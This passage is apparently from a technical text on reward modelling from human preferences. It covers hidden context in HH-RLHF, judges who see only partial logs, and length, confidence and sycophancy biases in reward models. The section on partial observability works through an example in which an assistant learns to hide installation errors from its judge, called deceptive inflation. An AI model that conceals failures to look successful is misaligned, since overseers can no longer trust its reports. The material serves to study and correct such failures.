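Hidden context is less harmful if it only adds independent noise with the same distribution to each answer's utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the fitted ranking then matches the ranking by average utility. This resembles the courier's choice between two roads, where unrelated variation in risk shrank the weights but left their proportions unchanged.

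Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a real case of hidden context. HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic released in 2022, combines comparisons by judges who looked for helpful answers with comparisons by judges who looked for harmless ones. The researchers trained reward models on each part and on both together. They gave each model pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers.

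| Training data | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |

One remedy is a model that predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer, with a wider range where judges seem to apply different standards. In one version, ranking answers by the bottom of that range instead of the middle cut the rate of harmful choices from 32.1% to 13.4% without changing accuracy on helpfulness. The method doesn't need a record of the hidden context, but it doesn't identify that context either.

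Recording the context may not be enough. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that in *HH-RLHF* the judges' objective is perfectly correlated with the type of prompt. Even if the objective is labelled, a network therefore has no examples of how someone focused on helpfulness would judge responses to the prompts in the harmlessness part.

### Judges who see only part of the result

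Sometimes the judge lacks information. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study assistants that work partly out of the judge's sight, for example by running commands on a computer. The judge sees only a log and has to guess what happened. A reward model fitted in the standard way then learns how good each result looks to the judge.

Let $J$ be a policy's true average value, $E^+$ the average amount by which the judge overestimates its results, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the judge underestimates them. The value that the judge perceives is

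$$J_{\text{obs}}=J+E^+-E^-.$$

Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the best one but is worse. Its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher than the best policy's and its $J$ is lower, so its $E^+-E^-$ must be higher. Either the judge overestimates it more, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or the judge underestimates it less, which they call overjustification because the policy gives up real value to make its good work visible.

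One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 6, a visible failure −4 and a hidden failure −5, and half of all attempts fail. Attempts with visible errors are worth 1 on average, and attempts with hidden errors are worth 0.5. When the log is silent, the judge thinks that the assistant hid a failure with probability $p$ and otherwise didn't try, which is worth 0. To the judge, a policy of hiding errors is therefore worth

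$$\tfrac12\,(6-5p),$$

which is more than 1 whenever $p$ is below 0.8. Even a judge who is 75% sure that silence means a hidden failure would teach the assistant to hide errors. In Lang and colleagues' own simulation of this task, the assistant's behaviour changed at exactly the level of suspicion their theory predicted.

A learner that knows how the judge interprets each log can do better, but may still not recover the true values. It cannot detect a change in the values if that change averages to zero under each of the judge's possible beliefs. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so the learner can infer only an average of the two values from the comparisons. When Lang and colleagues gave the learner the judge's beliefs in four small tests, it found the best policy in three, and they attribute one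 of those successes to luck.

The learner may also have to infer a hidden state, such as what a user wants or already knows. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that estimates the probability of each state from the history of the interaction. With $d$ features, $N$ comparisons and an average error of $\epsilon$ in those probabilities, their limit on the error in the reward weights has the form

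$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}}+C_2\sqrt{\epsilon},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Four times as many comparisons halve the first term but do nothing to the second, which shrinks only if the learner gets a better model of the hidden state. In simulations with up to 50,000 comparisons, the weights became more accurate as comparisons accumulated, and larger errors in the probabilities generally made them less accurate.

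The theorem assumes that the reward is linear and that judges respond to the best possible estimates from the same history. It therefore doesn't cover a judge who knows the hidden state directly.

### Length, confidence and style in current reward models

Reward models near the top of current rankings still rely on superficial features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa. For school mathematics problems, they compared a wrong answer with two versions of a correct one, averaging 171 and 477 words.

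The older model usually chose the correct answer when it was the longer one but did no better than chance when it was the shorter one, so it was using length as a proxy for correctness. Several of the newer models, whose developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalised wordiness enough to rank some concise wrong answers above long correct ones.

Other features also caused errors. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues also tested the models on questions that each otherwise got right, and when a user suggested a wrong answer, the models agreed with it 24% to 63% of the time. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type to the suspected causes.

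To correct for length, Fein and colleagues compare a reward model's average internal activity for long and short versions of the same answers. They use the difference as a direction and subtract each answer's component along it before computing the reward. In the older model, this cut the rank correlation between length and reward from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy across the five models on RewardBench2, a standard test, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

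The method couldn't reduce agreement with the user's wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a smaller effect with a different method. The correlation between length and reward was 0.533 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 0.468 for the corrected model, the lowest of the methods compared. A correlation of zero is not necessarily the right goal, because some longer answers are better. The mathematics test is more informative because it varies length while the answer stays correct.

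Some researchers add such features instead of removing them. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten language models explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. On HH-RLHF, this raised the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. The models already had the text on which all four measures depend, so having information in the input does not guarantee that a network will use it well. But better prediction does not establish that judges value length, which may only accompany something they value.

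*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) proposes first identifying the factors behind people's true preferences, then training the reward model only on those. Comparisons alone don't fully determine which factors these are, so any such method needs further assumptions.

### How correcting one feature can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small chatbot with a leading reward model, subtracting a penalty from the reward for each word fragment in an answer. The average answer shortened from 204 fragments to 170, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the chatbot's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the loss. Training without the penalty caused no such loss,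 which shows that the penalty was responsible. The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the errors, since shorter answers may also leave out useful reasoning.

The Gaussian formulas for the courier suggest how a penalty on one feature can change another. Developers usually make the chatbot pay for moving away from its starting policy, at a rate $\tau$ per nat of divergence. The best policy then multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$. If the features of the starting policy's answers are jointly Gaussian, a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of length changes average confidence by

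$$-\frac{\lambda}{\tau}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence}).$$

If shorter answers tend to sound more confident, length and confidence covary negatively, so a penalty on length makes answers sound more confident even though nobody changed the reward for confidence.

Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined an earlier correction that adjusts rewards for length across all prompts together. On one benchmark it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, all four recent models now favoured shorter ones, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before. A chatbot chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt matters more for its behaviour.

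### What carries over from linear models

Predictive accuracy on held-out trips could not show whether the courier's weights were right. Similarly, Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can show whether a correction to a reward model worked, even if the score uses the true reward. Their proof keeps the reward model, correction and test answers the same and varies only the chatbot's starting policy. The correction succeeds with one starting policy and lowers the true reward with another. The covariance formula makes this plausible, because the covariance depends on the starting policy's answers and not on the test answers.

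Researchers can tell these cases apart by measuring the true quality of the chatbot's own answers before and after the correction, along with other features that might have changed. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with all of this evidence. Researchers can also miss a change in a feature they didn't think to measure.

The linear bias formula assumes fixed features and has no proven counterpart for a network whose features change during training. It therefore cannot predict which proxy such a network will adopt or how heavily it will rely on that proxy. If developers freeze every layer except the last and train only that one, the reward is linear in fixed features, and the formula applies under its usual conditions.

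The teaching risk bound is equally hard to transfer, because it requires knowing which directions the learner cannot express. Lang and colleagues' analysis of what a judge's comparisons leave undetermined is similar in form but gives no general limit on the loss. In some of their examples, rewards that fit every comparison perfectly lead to policies with arbitrarily large regret.
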